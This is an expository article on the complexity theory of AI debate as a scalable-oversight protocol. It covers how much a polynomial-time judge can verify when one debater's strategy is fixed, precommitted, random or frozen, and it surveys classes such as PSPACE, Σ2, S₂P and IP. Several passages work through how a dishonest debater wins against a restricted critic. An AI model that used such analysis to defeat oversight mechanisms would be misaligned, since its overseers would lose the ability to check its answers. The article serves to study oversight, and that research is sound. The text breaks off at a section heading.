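# What a judge can verify in a debate when one debater's strategy is fixed

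## The debate game and the ways a debater can be fixed

A debate protocol is a set of rules under which two powerful debaters argue for opposite answers to a question before a much weaker judge, who then decides between them. Complexity theorists have used such games since the 1970s to sort problems by difficulty. AI researchers proposed them in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems whose work they cannot check unaided, a problem known as scalable oversight. In the standard version, each debater hears the other and can reply. If one side must instead settle its words or its strategy in advance, the judge may be able to verify much less or exactly as much as before, depending on the sense in which that side is "fixed".

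One way to fix a critic's strategy is to make it submit its objections before it sees the argument. Suppose the debate is about the number of primes below 2²⁰, which is 1,048,576. The true count is 82,025, but one debater, the arguer, says 82,026. The judge can add, subtract and test a single number for primality, but cannot work through a million numbers. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a debate for questions of this kind. The arguer splits the range in half and states a count for each half. The two counts must add up to the total, so if the total is false, at least one half has a false count. The critic points to that half, and the arguer splits it again. After twenty rounds a single number remains, and the judge tests whether it is prime. A critic that knows the true counts and sees each split before choosing a half wins every time.

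If the critic instead writes down its twenty choices of left or right before the debate begins, and the arguer reads them, the false total wins. At the first split, the arguer gives the true count for the half that the critic will choose and adds the surplus prime to its count for the other half. The debate then stays inside a range whose stated count is true, so the arguer can answer every later split honestly and describe the last number correctly. The critic knows as much about primes as before, and loses only because it can't see the arguer's counts before choosing a half.

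### The rules and the two guarantees

In the general debate game of Irving and colleagues, both debaters see the question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum. The scheme depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues treat whether this holds in a particular setting as an empirical question.

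The formal version replaces the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) defines a debate as a triple (A, B, V). Prover A argues for yes, prover B argues for no, and V is the judge, or verifier. In each round, each prover computes a message from the question and all messages from earlier rounds. After the last round, V reads the transcript and outputs 1 for yes or 0 for no. Turn-taking is the special case in which the provers alternate between real and empty messages.

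Such rules are worth something only if the truth has an advantage under them, which the definition splits into two guarantees:

- Completeness: if the correct answer is yes, then for every opponent B′, the judge accepts the debate between A and B′ with probability at least c.
- Soundness: if the correct answer is no, then for every opponent A′, the judge accepts the debate between A′ and B with probability at most s.

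The number c is above one half and s is below it. If nothing is random, c is 1 and s is 0, so the honest debater always wins. If the debate involves chance, repeating it and taking the majority verdict widens the gap between c and s. The dishonest opponents A′ and B′ may use unlimited computing time, while A and B must stay within the protocol's limit.

The order of the quantifiers determines how strong the guarantee is. The protocol specifies A and B before ranging over opponents, so one honest strategy has to beat all of them. A weaker guarantee is that for every opponent, some honest strategy beats it. A debater who relies on this weaker guarantee has to know which opponent it faces. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes the difference in game-theoretic terms. Under the paper's own protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it works against any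 opponent. Under an earlier protocol, every dishonest strategy has a winning reply, but the reply may depend on that strategy in complicated ways.

Either debater can be the honest one. In the prime-counting debate, the critic is honest because the arguer's stated total is false. If the arguer had said 82,025, the critic would be dishonest and would lose whichever half it chose. So a rule that binds the critic in advance cannot weaken completeness, which requires an honest arguer to win against every critic, because the rule only removes some of those critics. It can only weaken soundness, where the judge relies on the critic.

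### Measuring what a judge can decide

Complexity classes measure the power of a protocol. H is a polynomial-time judge, q is the question, and x and y are messages from the two debaters. ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for all".

- P holds the questions that the judge can answer alone, by computing H(q). Example: is this number prime?
- NP holds the questions where a yes has a short proof that the judge can check: ∃x H(q, x) = 1. Example: can three colours cover this map so that no two neighbours match?
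- Σ2 adds one objection: ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1. Example: is there a shorter logical formula that agrees with this one on every input? One debater offers the formula, and the other looks for an input on which the two differ.
- The polynomial hierarchy allows any constant number of such alternations. Example: can White force mate within three moves, on a chessboard of any size?
- PSPACE holds the questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Example: who wins a game of Go on a board of any size, with a polynomial limit on the number of turns?

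Each class on this list contains the ones above it. Almost everyone in the field believes that P is smaller than PSPACE, but nobody has proved it. Debates with polynomially many rounds can decide every problem in PSPACE when both sides can respond, and we can measure the effect of any restriction on a debater against this benchmark.

In these definitions H is an explicit algorithm, but human judgement is not. The usual stand-in is an oracle, which answers a question in one step and whose workings nobody can inspect. For example, an oracle might take one clause of a contract and return whether a careful lawyer would call it ambiguous. In the model that Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in 2023, the debaters and the judge can all query the same oracle. A debater's query represents a trained model's prediction of what a person would say, while the judge's query represents asking an actual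 person, so only the judge's queries use up human time. The oracle may also be stochastic, meaning that it can answer the same question differently on different occasions, which is one reason the guarantees are probabilistic.

### What "fixed" can mean

The competent critic in the prime-counting debate always follows the same rule, which is to work out the true counts and point to a half where the arguer's count is wrong. The half it chooses depends on the arguer's lies. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) defines a strategy as a rule that takes the question and the messages a debater has sent or received and gives a probability for each possible next message. In this sense, every debater with a strategy has a fixed strategy, even if it adapts fully to the opponent's messages.

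An oblivious debater's messages may not depend on what the opponent has said. Demirci, Say and Yakaryılmaz, in *The Complexity of Debate Checking*, formalize this restriction by letting one side, the refuter, write symbols that the other side, the prover, cannot see. They compare the prover to a deaf debater who learns what the refuter has said only when the refuter writes it on a board. If two histories look the same to the prover, its strategy must make the same move in both. In what they call a zero-information debate, the refuter hides everything, so all histories of the same length look the same to the prover, and a deterministic prover's messages form a single string of symbols.

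That string could be written before the debate starts without changing anything, so its writer is a precommitted debater. It then matters whether the opponent may read it. An arguer who reads the critic's text first can tailor its answer, whether it is honest or dishonest. If both texts stay sealed until the judge opens them, an honest arguer needs a single text that wins against anything the critic might have written. *Oblivious Complexity Classes Revisited* (Gajulapalli, Li and Volkovich, 2025) studies a sealed game of this sort, in which the prover on the right side must have a certificate that wins against any certificate from the other prover.

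Keeping the critic's list of twenty choices secret does not make the debate sound if the list is fixed. Soundness must hold against every possible arguer, and one of those arguers hides the surplus prime in the half that the first choice on the list misses. That arguer can do this by luck, without seeing the list, so the guarantee fails just as it did when the list was public. Secrecy helps only if the critic drew the list at random, and random choices give almost no protection in this debate. An arguer with a surplus prime to hide puts it in one half and escapes the first time the critic picks the other. The critic wins only if it picks the false half twenty times in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 1,048,576.

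A critic that flips a coin at each turn has the same tiny chance, and its choices don't need to be hidden in a drawer because nobody can predict them. Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, in *Random Debaters and the Hardness of Approximating Stochastic Functions*, analyse debates in which one player writes a uniformly random string at each turn. Such a player is oblivious, and its strategy takes minimal computation. Random moves can help a judge far more under rules other than prime-counting by halves.

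A harsher restriction hides even the question from the prover. *Input-Oblivious Proof Systems and a Uniform Complexity Perspective on P/poly* (Goldreich and Meir, 2014) considers an honest prover who knows only the question's length, so the same text has to prove every true claim of that length. The cheating prover is unrestricted. Some problems can still be proved this way. Gajulapalli and colleagues give the example of colouring an n-by-m grid with c colours so that no square has four corners of the same colour. If n, m and c are written in unary (n as a row of n ones, for example), there are only a modest number of questions of any given length, and a single text can list a valid colouring for each grid that has one. Their own game applies the restriction to two provers, with one winning certificate for all the yes-questions of a given length and another for all the no-questions.

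Machine learning adds a sense of "fixed" that has little to do with the others. Developers would train debaters by self-play, with each side adjusting to the other. If they stop updating one side and keep training the other, the first becomes a frozen opponent. It still responds to the other side's messages, so it is adaptive, but nothing ensures that it plays well. The side still in training learns to beat only this opponent, whereas even the weaker promise described above covered every opponent in turn. Irving and colleagues raise a related worry about unstable training, in which agents learn to be honest, forget how to defend against dishonesty, and then lose when a dishonest strategy reappears.

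### Why the best strategy is already a fixed one

Suppose that the debaters take turns, that each sees every message, and that the debate must end. The possible debates then form a finite tree that branches at each message, and the judge's verdict determines the winner at the end of each branch. We can work backwards from these endings to label every position with the debater who can force a win from it. If the debater about to speak has a message that leads to a position with its own label, the current position gets that label too. Otherwise, it gets the opponent's label. The debater whose label is on the opening position can win by always choosing a message that keeps the label.

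*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same fact with quantifiers. Let α₁, …, αₖ be the messages of the debater arguing for no, β₁, …, βₖ those of the debater arguing for yes, and M the judge. The yes debater can force a win when ∀α₁ ∃β₁ … ∀αₖ ∃βₖ M = 1. Negating this statement swaps "for all" and "there is" and gives ∃α₁ ∀β₁ … ∃αₖ ∀βₖ M = 0, which is the condition for the no debater to force a win. So for any question and any deterministic judge, one of the debaters can force a win. Whether that debater is also the one with the correct answer depends on how well the judge is designed.

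A winning strategy can be written down in full before the debate begins. Condon and colleagues draw it as a subtree with one branch wherever the strategist speaks and all branches wherever the opponent does. The opponent can study the strategy and find nothing to exploit, because it already includes a response to every possible argument. In the prime-counting debate, the arguer could exploit knowing that the critic would begin by pointing left, but it gains nothing from knowing that the critic will point to a false half. With open moves, then, a fixed strategy does a debater no harm, even if the opponent knows it, provided it is a winning one.

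For such open games, the two orders of quantifiers are also equivalent if computing power is unlimited. If no single honest strategy beat every opponent, we could use the marks on the tree to find one opponent that beats every honest strategy, so the weaker promise would fail too. This argument fails when computing power is limited, because the strategy given by the tree may take far too long to find.

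Hidden moves can also limit what a critic can guarantee. Imagine a one-round game in which the arguer and the critic each write a bit, and the critic wins if the bits match. A critic who sees the arguer's bit first can copy it and always win. If they write at the same moment, the arguer can beat either bit the critic might settle on by writing the other, so the best the critic can guarantee is to win half the time by flipping a coin. The critic loses the guaranteed win because it can't see the arguer's bit, not because its strategy is fixed, since "flip a coin" and "copy the arguer" are both fixed strategies. Irving and colleagues refer to equilibria instead of optimal play because some of their variants have simultaneous turns. They also note that a model's limited capacity can make a game with open moves resemble one with hidden moves.

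A fixed debater can also lose because it does not have a winning strategy. A critic that always points left is fixed, and so is a frozen network that has never encountered a certain trick. Both lose to an arguer that has found their weakness, even if they can see every move.

The honest critic has a winning strategy, but it can take too much computation to carry out. The critic's instruction about primes fits in one sentence, but following it requires knowing the true counts. Irving and colleagues report that the best known method takes close to 2^(n/2) steps for numbers of n bits. That is about a thousand steps at 20 bits, but about 2¹⁰⁰ at 200 bits, which is too many for any real critic.

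The same consideration determines whether a precommitted debater can overcome its handicap by submitting a program instead of a list of messages. The judge would run the program on the arguer's statements and read its replies, so the critic would lose nothing by writing first. Goldreich and Meir use this kind of text for a prover that knows only the length of the question. The text describes a small circuit that, given any true claim of that length, produces a proof for the judge to check. This works only if such a small circuit exists and the judge has the resources to run it.

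Four questions, then, pin down any setting in which someone calls a debater fixed.

| Question | Possible answers | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Who is fixed? | The honest debater; the dishonest debater; whoever holds a certain role, such as critic | A limit on the honest side can destroy a guarantee, while a limit on the dishonest side cannot. A limit on a role does one or the other, depending on whether the claim is true. |
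| What is fixed? | A rule that still reacts; the messages for this question; one text for all questions of a given length; a trained network that no longer updates | A winning rule that reacts loses nothing. Messages settled in advance cannot follow the opponent's lie, and a frozen network may simply play badly. |
| Who knows it? | The opponent, before it speaks; only the judge, at the end; nobody, because coins decide as the debate goes on | An opponent who has read the messages can aim around them. If the text stays sealed, an honest opponent must win without tailoring its reply. |
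| How costly is the fixed rule to compute? | Cheap enough for the judge to run; polynomial time for the debater; exponential time | A rule that the judge can run may be handed in as a program. A rule that takes exponential time helps only a debater with unlimited computing power. |

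## 1976 to 2008: alternating moves, and moves written in advance

The theorem that debaters who respond to each other can let a judge decide any problem in PSPACE is about four decades older than AI debate. Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer published it in full in *Alternation* in 1981, after preliminary versions appeared at a conference in 1976. They studied a computer whose run branches at certain steps. The run succeeds at an existential step if at least one branch succeeds, and at a universal step only if every branch does. If one player picks the branch at existential steps and an opponent picks it at universal steps, the computer accepts exactly when the first player can force a win. Chandra and colleagues proved that the problems such computers can solve in polynomial time are exactly those in PSPACE.

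### Why two responding debaters reach PSPACE

The simplest version of the game uses a logical statement, such as "there is a bit a such that for every bit b there is a bit c for which a or b is 1, and c differs from b". The yes debater chooses a, the no debater chooses b, and the yes debater chooses c. The judge puts the three values into the formula and evaluates it. The yes debater can always win by choosing a = 1 and then making c the opposite of b. Statements of this kind, with any number of "there is" and "for all" bits, are called quantified Boolean formulas. A formula is true exactly when the yes debater can force a win.

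One half of the proof that debate equals PSPACE shows that debates of polynomial length can decide only problems in PSPACE. A debate of 100 one-bit moves has 2¹⁰⁰ possible endings, far too many to store, but a computer can visit them one at a time. It follows one line of play to the end, runs the judge on it, steps back a move, tries the other bit and reuses the memory. As it steps back, it labels each position with the debater who can force a win, using the rule from the previous section. The computer stores only the current line of play, one partial result per move and the judge's working memory, so the search needs only polynomial memory, though it takes exponential time.

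The other half shows that debate reaches every problem in PSPACE, using a debate like the prime-counting one. Suppose a computer with s cells of memory can answer the question. A snapshot of the computer records its memory contents, its internal state and its place on the tape. There are at most cˢ different snapshots for some constant c. A longer run would repeat a snapshot and loop, so if the computer accepts, it does so within cˢ steps. The yes debater claims that the starting snapshot leads to an accepting one within that many steps, and names the snapshot at the midpoint. The no debater picks one half to dispute, the yes debater names the midpoint of that half, and so on. After a number of rounds proportional to s, only a single step is in dispute, and the judge checks it.

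If the original claim is true, the yes debater names the real snapshots and wins. If it is false, at least one half is false whichever snapshot the yes debater names, and the no debater picks a false half. With 100 bits of memory, and counting only the memory contents, the run may last 2¹⁰⁰ steps. The debate takes 100 rounds with one 100-bit snapshot in each, or about 10,000 bits of argument. The no debater needs to see each snapshot before choosing, as the critic needed to see the arguer's counts.

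Irving and colleagues took this equivalence from a textbook and treated each quantifier as a debater's turn. How often the turn passes matters more than how much the debaters write. Chandra and colleagues also showed that if the turn passes only a constant number of times, dividing the moves into k blocks, the result is level k of the polynomial hierarchy, even if each block is polynomially long.

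Some replies are unnecessary. In their 2026 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues considered debates with a round that the judge never looks at. Deleting that round could leave the honest debater unable to continue, since its next message may depend on what the opponent wrote there. They solve this by having the honest debater assume that the opponent wrote 0. A cheating opponent could have written 0, so a strategy that beats every opponent still wins. This solution fails when the judge compares a message with the reply to it.

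### The copying game

Consider the statement "for every string x of n bits there is a string y equal to x", which is plainly true. The no debater writes x, the yes debater writes y, and the judge accepts if the two strings are the same. This is the bit-matching game from the previous section stretched to n bits, and the yes debater's prospects depend on what each side has seen when it writes:

- If the yes debater sees x first, it copies x and always wins.
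- If it has to commit to y in secret and the no debater picks x at random, it wins with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which is 1/1024 for n = 10. Drawing y at random gives the yes debater the same odds against every x, so neither side can improve on this.
- If the no debater reads y before writing x, it writes any other string and the yes debater always loses.

So the judge nearly always rejects a true statement under the second rule, and always does under the third. Binding the yes debater destroys completeness here, whereas binding the critic in the prime-counting debate destroyed soundness.

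Showing y first swaps the quantifiers. The original statement has the form ∀x ∃y (x = y), but a yes debater who writes first defends ∃y ∀x (x = y), the false claim that a single string equals every string. The judge correctly evaluates this claim, which is different from the original statement.

The copying game shows only that committed debaters fail under one set of rules. The judge could see without any help that every string has a copy, and under different rules the yes debater could hand in the program "copy x" instead of a string. To measure how much a restriction limits debate, we have to keep the restriction fixed, vary the judge's rules, and ask which questions some judge could decide.

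### The cost of a known rule

Suppose that the no debater always follows a rule f, which takes the question and the messages so far and produces the next message in polynomial time. The rule may react to everything the yes debater writes. Even so, the no debater doesn't need to be present. The yes debater can send all its messages x₁, …, xₙ at once, and the judge can compute f's replies. The judge answers yes for some choice of messages exactly when

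∃x₁, …, xₙ H(q, x₁, f(q, x₁), x₂, f(q, x₁, x₂), …) = 1.

This is the form that defines NP. If the yes debater follows f instead, the judge answers yes when f wins against every list of messages. The "there is" becomes "for all", so the problem is in coNP, the class of questions where a no has a short proof. However many rounds the debate has, fixing one side to a known rule that is quick to compute puts the problem in NP or coNP. It can't guarantee a lower class in general, because when the rule is to always stay silent, the other debater can still submit an ordinary proof.

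If the honest debaters on both sides have polynomial-time rules, the problem is in P. The judge can run the two rules against each other, and the rule for the correct side will win because it beats every opponent. Debate between efficient honest debaters can therefore reduce a polynomial-time judge's work, but it can't help the judge decide problems outside P.

When f takes longer than polynomial time, the judge can't compute the replies but could still obtain them from an oracle for f. The same formula then puts the problem in NP with access to f, written NPᶠ. How much this includes depends on f:

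- If f takes polynomial time, NPᶠ is just NP.
- If f takes polynomial time with an oracle for NP, NPᶠ lies inside Σ2.
- If f plays the formula game perfectly, NPᶠ is all of PSPACE. A computer can find perfect moves in polynomial memory by searching the tree, so NPᶠ never goes beyond PSPACE.

A debater with a winning rule still wins when held to it, as the labelled game tree showed. But the computation needed to follow the rule then limits what the judge can verify. If perfect play against every false formula took only polynomial time, every PSPACE problem would be in NP.

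The same deduction applies to a frozen opponent, with one adjustment. Its network may have to grow with the length of the question, so each length may need its own network instead of one program for all lengths. If the networks stay polynomial in size, the problem is in NP once the judge has the network for that length built in. This limits what such a debate could decide, whether or not the network plays well.

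### One side writes everything before the other replies

If the yes debater writes its whole contribution x first, and the no debater reads it before writing y, the judge's answer is yes when ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1. Debates of this form decide exactly the problems in Σ2. Splitting either text into rounds would change nothing, since the yes debater can't react and the no debater has already read everything. If the no debater writes first, the condition is ∀y ∃x H(q, x, y) = 1. This defines Π2, which contains the complements of the problems in Σ2, meaning the same problems with the yes and no answers exchanged.

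In the Σ2 protocol, an honest debater arguing yes needs one text that withstands every objection, while an honest debater arguing no only needs an objection to the text it is given. The copying game has the Π2 order because its "for all" comes first, and it fails when a judge imposes the Σ2 order, in which "there exists" comes first.

### Both sides write at once

The sealed game, in which the honest debater needs a text that wins against everything, has a complexity class of its own. Ran Canetti introduced the class in 1996. So, independently, did Russell and Sundaram (1995), in *Symmetric Alternation Captures BPP*. They had begun with a question from Uriel Feige about provers who lack full access to each other's strategies, and they took up the version with a single exchange as a first step. The class is called S₂P, and its definition has two clauses:

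- If the answer is yes, there is a y such that H(q, y, z) = 1 for every z.
- If the answer is no, there is a z such that H(q, y, z) = 0 for every y.

Cai (2001), in *S_2^p ⊆ ZPP^NP*, calls such a winning text an irrefutable proof. Neither side has one in the copying game, because any x loses to a copy of itself and any y loses to any string that differs from it. The rule "accept if they match" therefore doesn't meet the definition.

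Suppose the question is whether the shortest round trip through fifty towns is an even number of kilometres long, with all distances in whole kilometres. Each debater submits a route. The judge adds up the distances, keeps the shorter route and answers yes if its length is even. An honest debater submits a shortest route, and the opponent can at best match its length, so the judge's answer is correct. A route from a single prover would not be enough, because it doesn't show that no shorter route exists.

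Russell and Sundaram proved that the class includes every problem that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve with an oracle for NP. Each debater, without seeing the other's submission, submits a complete record of the algorithm's run, including the oracle's answers and a short proof for every yes. If the records agree, the judge reads off the result. If they differ, the first difference must be an oracle answer, since every other step follows from the one before. One debater claims yes at that point, and the judge checks the proof. If it is valid, that debater wins. Otherwise, the opponent wins.

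Canetti's definition differs slightly in requiring that both provers be able to prove the right answer, whichever it is. To show that the two definitions are equivalent, Cai adds one bit to each text to mark which answer it supports. If both texts support the same answer, the judge accepts it. Otherwise, the judge compares the texts under the original rule. This is similar to the debate game in AI safety, where each debater begins by stating an answer.

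S₂P lies inside both Σ2 and Π2. When the answer is yes, some text y beats every opposing text z, as ∃y ∀z requires. No such y can exist when the answer is no, because the other side then has a text that beats every y. Russell and Sundaram thought it unlikely that S₂P equals the overlap of Σ2 and Π2. They built an oracle that separates the two, but only for machines restricted to "positive" queries, for which enlarging the oracle can never turn acceptance into rejection.

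Cai found a tighter bound. He proved that S₂P lies inside ZPPᴺᴾ, the class of problems that a randomised polynomial-time algorithm can solve with an NP oracle, where the algorithm may occasionally give up but never answers wrongly. Say that the debaters' texts have n bits. The algorithm eliminates possible no texts as follows:

1. Start a list with any yes text.
2. Ask the oracle whether some no text beats every text on the list. If there is none, answer yes, because an irrefutable no text would have beaten them all.
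3. If at most n² no texts beat the whole list, obtain them all and test each for being irrefutable. Answer no if one passes, and yes otherwise.
4. If more than n² remain, draw a random sample of them and ask for a yes text that beats the whole sample. If there is none, answer no. If there is one, add it to the list and go back to step 2.

A yes text that beats the whole sample very probably beats at least half of the remaining no texts. There are initially 2ⁿ no texts, so about n passes are enough to finish.

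The algorithm can stop in step 2 or 3 without having found an irrefutable yes text. Fortnow (2025) showed in *Search versus Decision for S_2^P* that finding one is equivalent to TFNPᴺᴾ, the class of search problems where a solution always exists and a polynomial-time machine with an NP oracle can check it. So producing an irrefutable text, as an honest debater must, is a different task from knowing which side has one.

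Sealed texts are much less limiting if the debaters can exchange them repeatedly. Russell and Sundaram studied k exchanges in sequence, with each text able to depend on those from earlier exchanges, and found that the resulting class includes level k of the polynomial hierarchy. With polynomially many exchanges, the debate reaches PSPACE. This follows because the judge can ignore one of the two texts in each exchange, which leaves ordinary turn-taking.

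### Texts drawn at random

In the copying game, a committed yes debater did best by drawing its string at random. Random choice can help in other games with sealed texts too, which raises the question of whether it lets a judge decide more than S₂P. *On the Complexity of Succinct Zero-Sum Games*, by Fortnow, Impagliazzo and colleagues, answered this in 2008. A zero-sum game is a table with a row for each text of one player, a column for each text of the other, and a payoff in each cell. The game is succinct if a small circuit computes the payoffs, so nobody has to write out an exponentially large table. A judge's rule H is such a circuit, with a payoff of 1 when the yes debater wins.

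A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over texts. Each such game has a value v, by von Neumann's minmax theorem. The yes debater has a mixed strategy that wins with probability at least v against any opponent, and the no debater has one that keeps the yes debater's probability of winning to at most v. Either debater could announce its distribution in advance without reducing the chance of winning it can guarantee, as long as the text it draws stays secret. The games useful for debate are those where v is well above one half when the answer is yes and well below one half when the answer is no.

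Fortnow and colleagues proved that telling these two cases apart is complete for the promise version of S₂P, in which the judge need only be right on questions that fall into one case or the other. So when there is a clear gap in the odds, randomising the texts doesn't take the judge beyond S₂P.

Their proof replaces each distribution with a list. In *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, Lipton and Young (2002) had shown that a player can come close to optimal play by choosing uniformly at random from a short list of texts, whose length is logarithmic in the number of texts available to the opponent. If each side has N possible texts, ln N / (2ε²) entries are enough to come within ε of the optimum. For texts of 1,000 bits and ε = 0.1, that is about 35,000 entries, against 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible texts. Each debater openly submits its whole list instead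 of a random draw. The judge plays every entry on one list against every entry on the other and compares the average result with one half. A good list wins against any opposing list, so the list is itself an irrefutable text.

The debaters can supply the random bits for a judge that needs them. Suppose a judge checks a proof with a randomised test that accepts good proofs of true claims with probability above 2/3, and any proof of a false claim with probability below 1/3. The yes debater submits the proof and a string of bits, and the no debater submits another string. The judge combines the strings bit by bit, taking 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree, and uses the result as its random bits. If either string is uniformly random, so is the result, so neither debater can rig the test alone. Fortnow and colleagues used this method to give a new proof that S₂P contains all problems with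 such tests. Russell and Sundaram had proved this first.

In the copying game the value is 2⁻ⁿ, while for a false statement of the form ∀x ∃y the value is 0, because the no debater can write an x that has no answer. A true statement therefore gives the yes debater a better chance, but a judge would have to watch around 2ⁿ games to notice. Fortnow and colleagues use the same difference to show that estimating the value of a succinct game to within a constant factor is at least as hard as every problem in Π2. If Σ2 contained that estimation problem, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to Σ2. As far as anyone knows, computing the exact value is harder still, since it is complete for EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time.

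The same paper describes how to find near-optimal mixed strategies by repeated play. One player starts with a uniform distribution over its texts. In each round, the opponent sees the current distribution and gives its best reply, and the player then lowers the probability of each text according to how much that text lost to the reply. After T rounds, the average of all the distributions is within 3√(ln N / T) of optimal, but this guarantee doesn't cover the last distribution. With 1,000-bit texts and an error of 0.1, the method takes about 624,000 rounds. The distributions are too large to write down, but each depends only on the replies so far, so a randomised algorithm can sample from it using an NP oracle, which gives a second proof of Cai's bound.

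### One text for every question of a length

In *Oblivious Symmetric Alternation*, Chakaravarthy and Roy (2006) restricted the sealed game further. One irrefutable text must work for all the yes-questions of a given length, and another for all the no-questions of that length. The resulting class, O₂P, lies inside S₂P, which allows but does not require a different text for each question.

Every problem in O₂P also has polynomial-size circuits, although finding them may be very hard. The circuit for questions of a given length is the judge with the two winning texts for that length built in. On each such question, the text for the correct answer beats the other, so the circuit needs no debaters. Gajulapalli and colleagues showed in 2025 that no single polynomial is enough for the whole class. For each k, they constructed a problem in O₂P that circuits of size nᵏ cannot solve.

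Some of the bounds so far follow from the definitions in a line or two, while others rest on longer proofs:

| Arrangement | What a judge can decide | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Both debaters respond, for polynomially many turns | PSPACE | Theorem of Chandra and colleagues |
| One debater follows a known polynomial-time rule | NP if it is the no debater, coNP if it is the yes debater | Short deduction |
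| The no debater follows a costlier rule f | At most NP with access to f | Short deduction |
| One debater writes everything, then the other replies | Σ2 if the yes debater writes first, Π2 if the no debater does | Definitions |
| Both write at once | S₂P, which lies inside ZPPᴺᴾ | Definition, and Cai's theorem for the bound |
| Both write at once and may draw their texts at random, with a clear gap in the odds | S₂P | Theorem of Fortnow and colleagues |
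| Both write at once, with one text per side for each question length | O₂P, which has polynomial-size circuits | Definition, and a short deduction for the circuits |

### When a winning strategy is too long to hand in

A committed debater could escape most of these limits by submitting a whole strategy if it were short enough, but a strategy written as a table rarely is. If the opponent writes one bit per round and the strategist answers with one bit, a table for n rounds needs 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ = 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 entries, which is 2,097,150 for 20 rounds and about 2.5 × 10³⁰ for 100. The copying game played bit by bit needs a table of the same size, but the program "repeat the opponent's last bit" can replace it.

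A short program can play every game perfectly by searching the tree and picking a winning move, but a polynomial-time judge can't run that program and would need a small circuit instead.

A theorem by Richard Karp and Richard Lipton concerns a similar situation. It assumes that small circuits can solve satisfiability, the NP problem of finding values that make a logical formula true. Any Π2 statement can be written as "for every s, the formula φₛ is satisfiable". The yes debater submits a circuit for satisfiability, and the no debater submits a string s for which it claims that φₛ has no solution. The judge runs the circuit on φₛ and accepts if the output satisfies the formula. A correct circuit therefore wins against every s when the statement is true, but when it is false, some φₛ has no solution and the no debater can win against any circuit by submitting that s. Cai credits Samik Sengupta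 with noticing that, by this argument, the entire polynomial hierarchy would collapse to S₂P.

The same idea applies to full debates. Suppose that for every true quantified Boolean formula, some polynomial-size circuit could carry out a winning strategy for the yes debater. The yes debater would submit the circuit C, and the no debater would read it and write down all its own moves y. The judge would run C to fill in the yes debater's replies and then evaluate the formula. If the formula is true, some C wins against every y. If it is false, the no debater can work out what C will do and write a list of moves that defeats it. The formula is therefore true exactly when ∃C ∀y H′(q, C, y) = 1, where H′ is the judge that runs the circuit, and this is a Σ2 condition. By the cited theorem, every problem in PSPACE translates into quantified Boolean formulas, so PSPACE would equal Σ2.

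PSPACE would collapse further, into S₂P and therefore into ZPPᴺᴾ. Negating a false formula gives a true one with the debaters' roles exchanged, so the no debater would have small winning circuits too. Both debaters could then submit their circuits without seeing each other's, and the judge would run one against the other. If a single circuit on each side could play every formula of a given length, PSPACE would even equal O₂P.

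Complexity theorists generally expect none of this to happen. If they are right, no polynomial bounds the size of the circuits needed for winning play. In some debates, an honest debater with unlimited computing power could then answer every move during the debate, but could not give the judge a usable set of instructions for doing so in advance.

That conclusion is conditional, because nobody has proved that PSPACE is larger than Σ2, S₂P, O₂P or even NP. All four contain P, so proving that any of them is smaller than PSPACE would also separate P from PSPACE. Unconditional separations are known only when the judge consults an oracle and the debaters have to argue about answers that no one can compute from a description.

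## 1983 to 1997: an opponent that only flips coins

Despite the limits on committed debaters, a judge needs only one responsive debater to decide every problem in PSPACE. The other debater can ignore everything its opponent writes and flip a coin for each bit of its own messages, provided that the opponent reads each message before writing its next reply.

### Games against nature

Papadimitriou (1983) studied "games against nature", in which one player tries to win and the other moves at random. In *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, Feigenbaum (1998) describes them as games in which a yes debater and a coin-flipper alternate for polynomially many moves, and a polynomial-time judge then reads the whole game. The yes debater's best chance of winning is at least 1/2 if the answer is yes and below 1/2 if it is no. Papadimitriou proved that the problems these games can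 decide are exactly those in PSPACE.

Quantified Boolean formulas show why. When coin flips set the k "for all" bits, the yes debater can always win if the formula is true. If it is false, every strategy loses to at least one of the 2ᵏ possible coin sequences, so the yes debater wins with probability at most 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. Adding a coin flip that makes the yes debater lose outright half the time moves the dividing line between true and false formulas from 1 to 1/2. Conversely, a computer can find the yes debater's best chance of winning in polynomial memory by searching the game tree as before, but averaging over the outcomes of each coin flip.

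A judge watching the play would rarely notice the difference. The statement "every string of 100 bits contains a 0" is false because of the string of 100 ones, but coins produce that string only once in 2¹⁰⁰ games. The yes debater's chance of winning is on the correct side of the threshold, but the judge could not feasibly watch enough games to tell which side that is.

Babai and Moran (1988) therefore required a gap. In their Arthur-Merlin games, Arthur moves at random and Merlin plays as well as possible. Merlin's chance of winning must be above 2/3 if the answer is yes and below 1/3 if it is no. A judge who watches a hundred games and takes the majority verdict has less than a one in a thousand chance of being wrong.

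At the time, this looked like a severe restriction. Babai and Moran wrote that games without the gap give substantially more powerful classes. They also noted that every natural problem known to have a long Arthur-Merlin game had one with two moves. In an interactive proof, one prover exchanges messages with a judge who flips coins, and IP is the class of problems that have such proofs. Lund, Fortnow and colleagues recall in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (1992) that most theorists had believed IP was little larger than NP.

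Two results, thirteen days apart, overturned this belief. According to Mittmann (2006), in *IP = PSPACE*, Lund and colleagues showed on 13 December 1989 that IP contains the whole polynomial hierarchy. Adi Shamir extended the result to PSPACE on 26 December and published the proof in *IP = PSPACE* (Shamir, 1992). IP can't be larger than PSPACE, because the memory-saving search with averages works here too. So requiring the gap doesn't reduce what the judge can verify when the game has polynomially many rounds.

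### How random questions catch a lie

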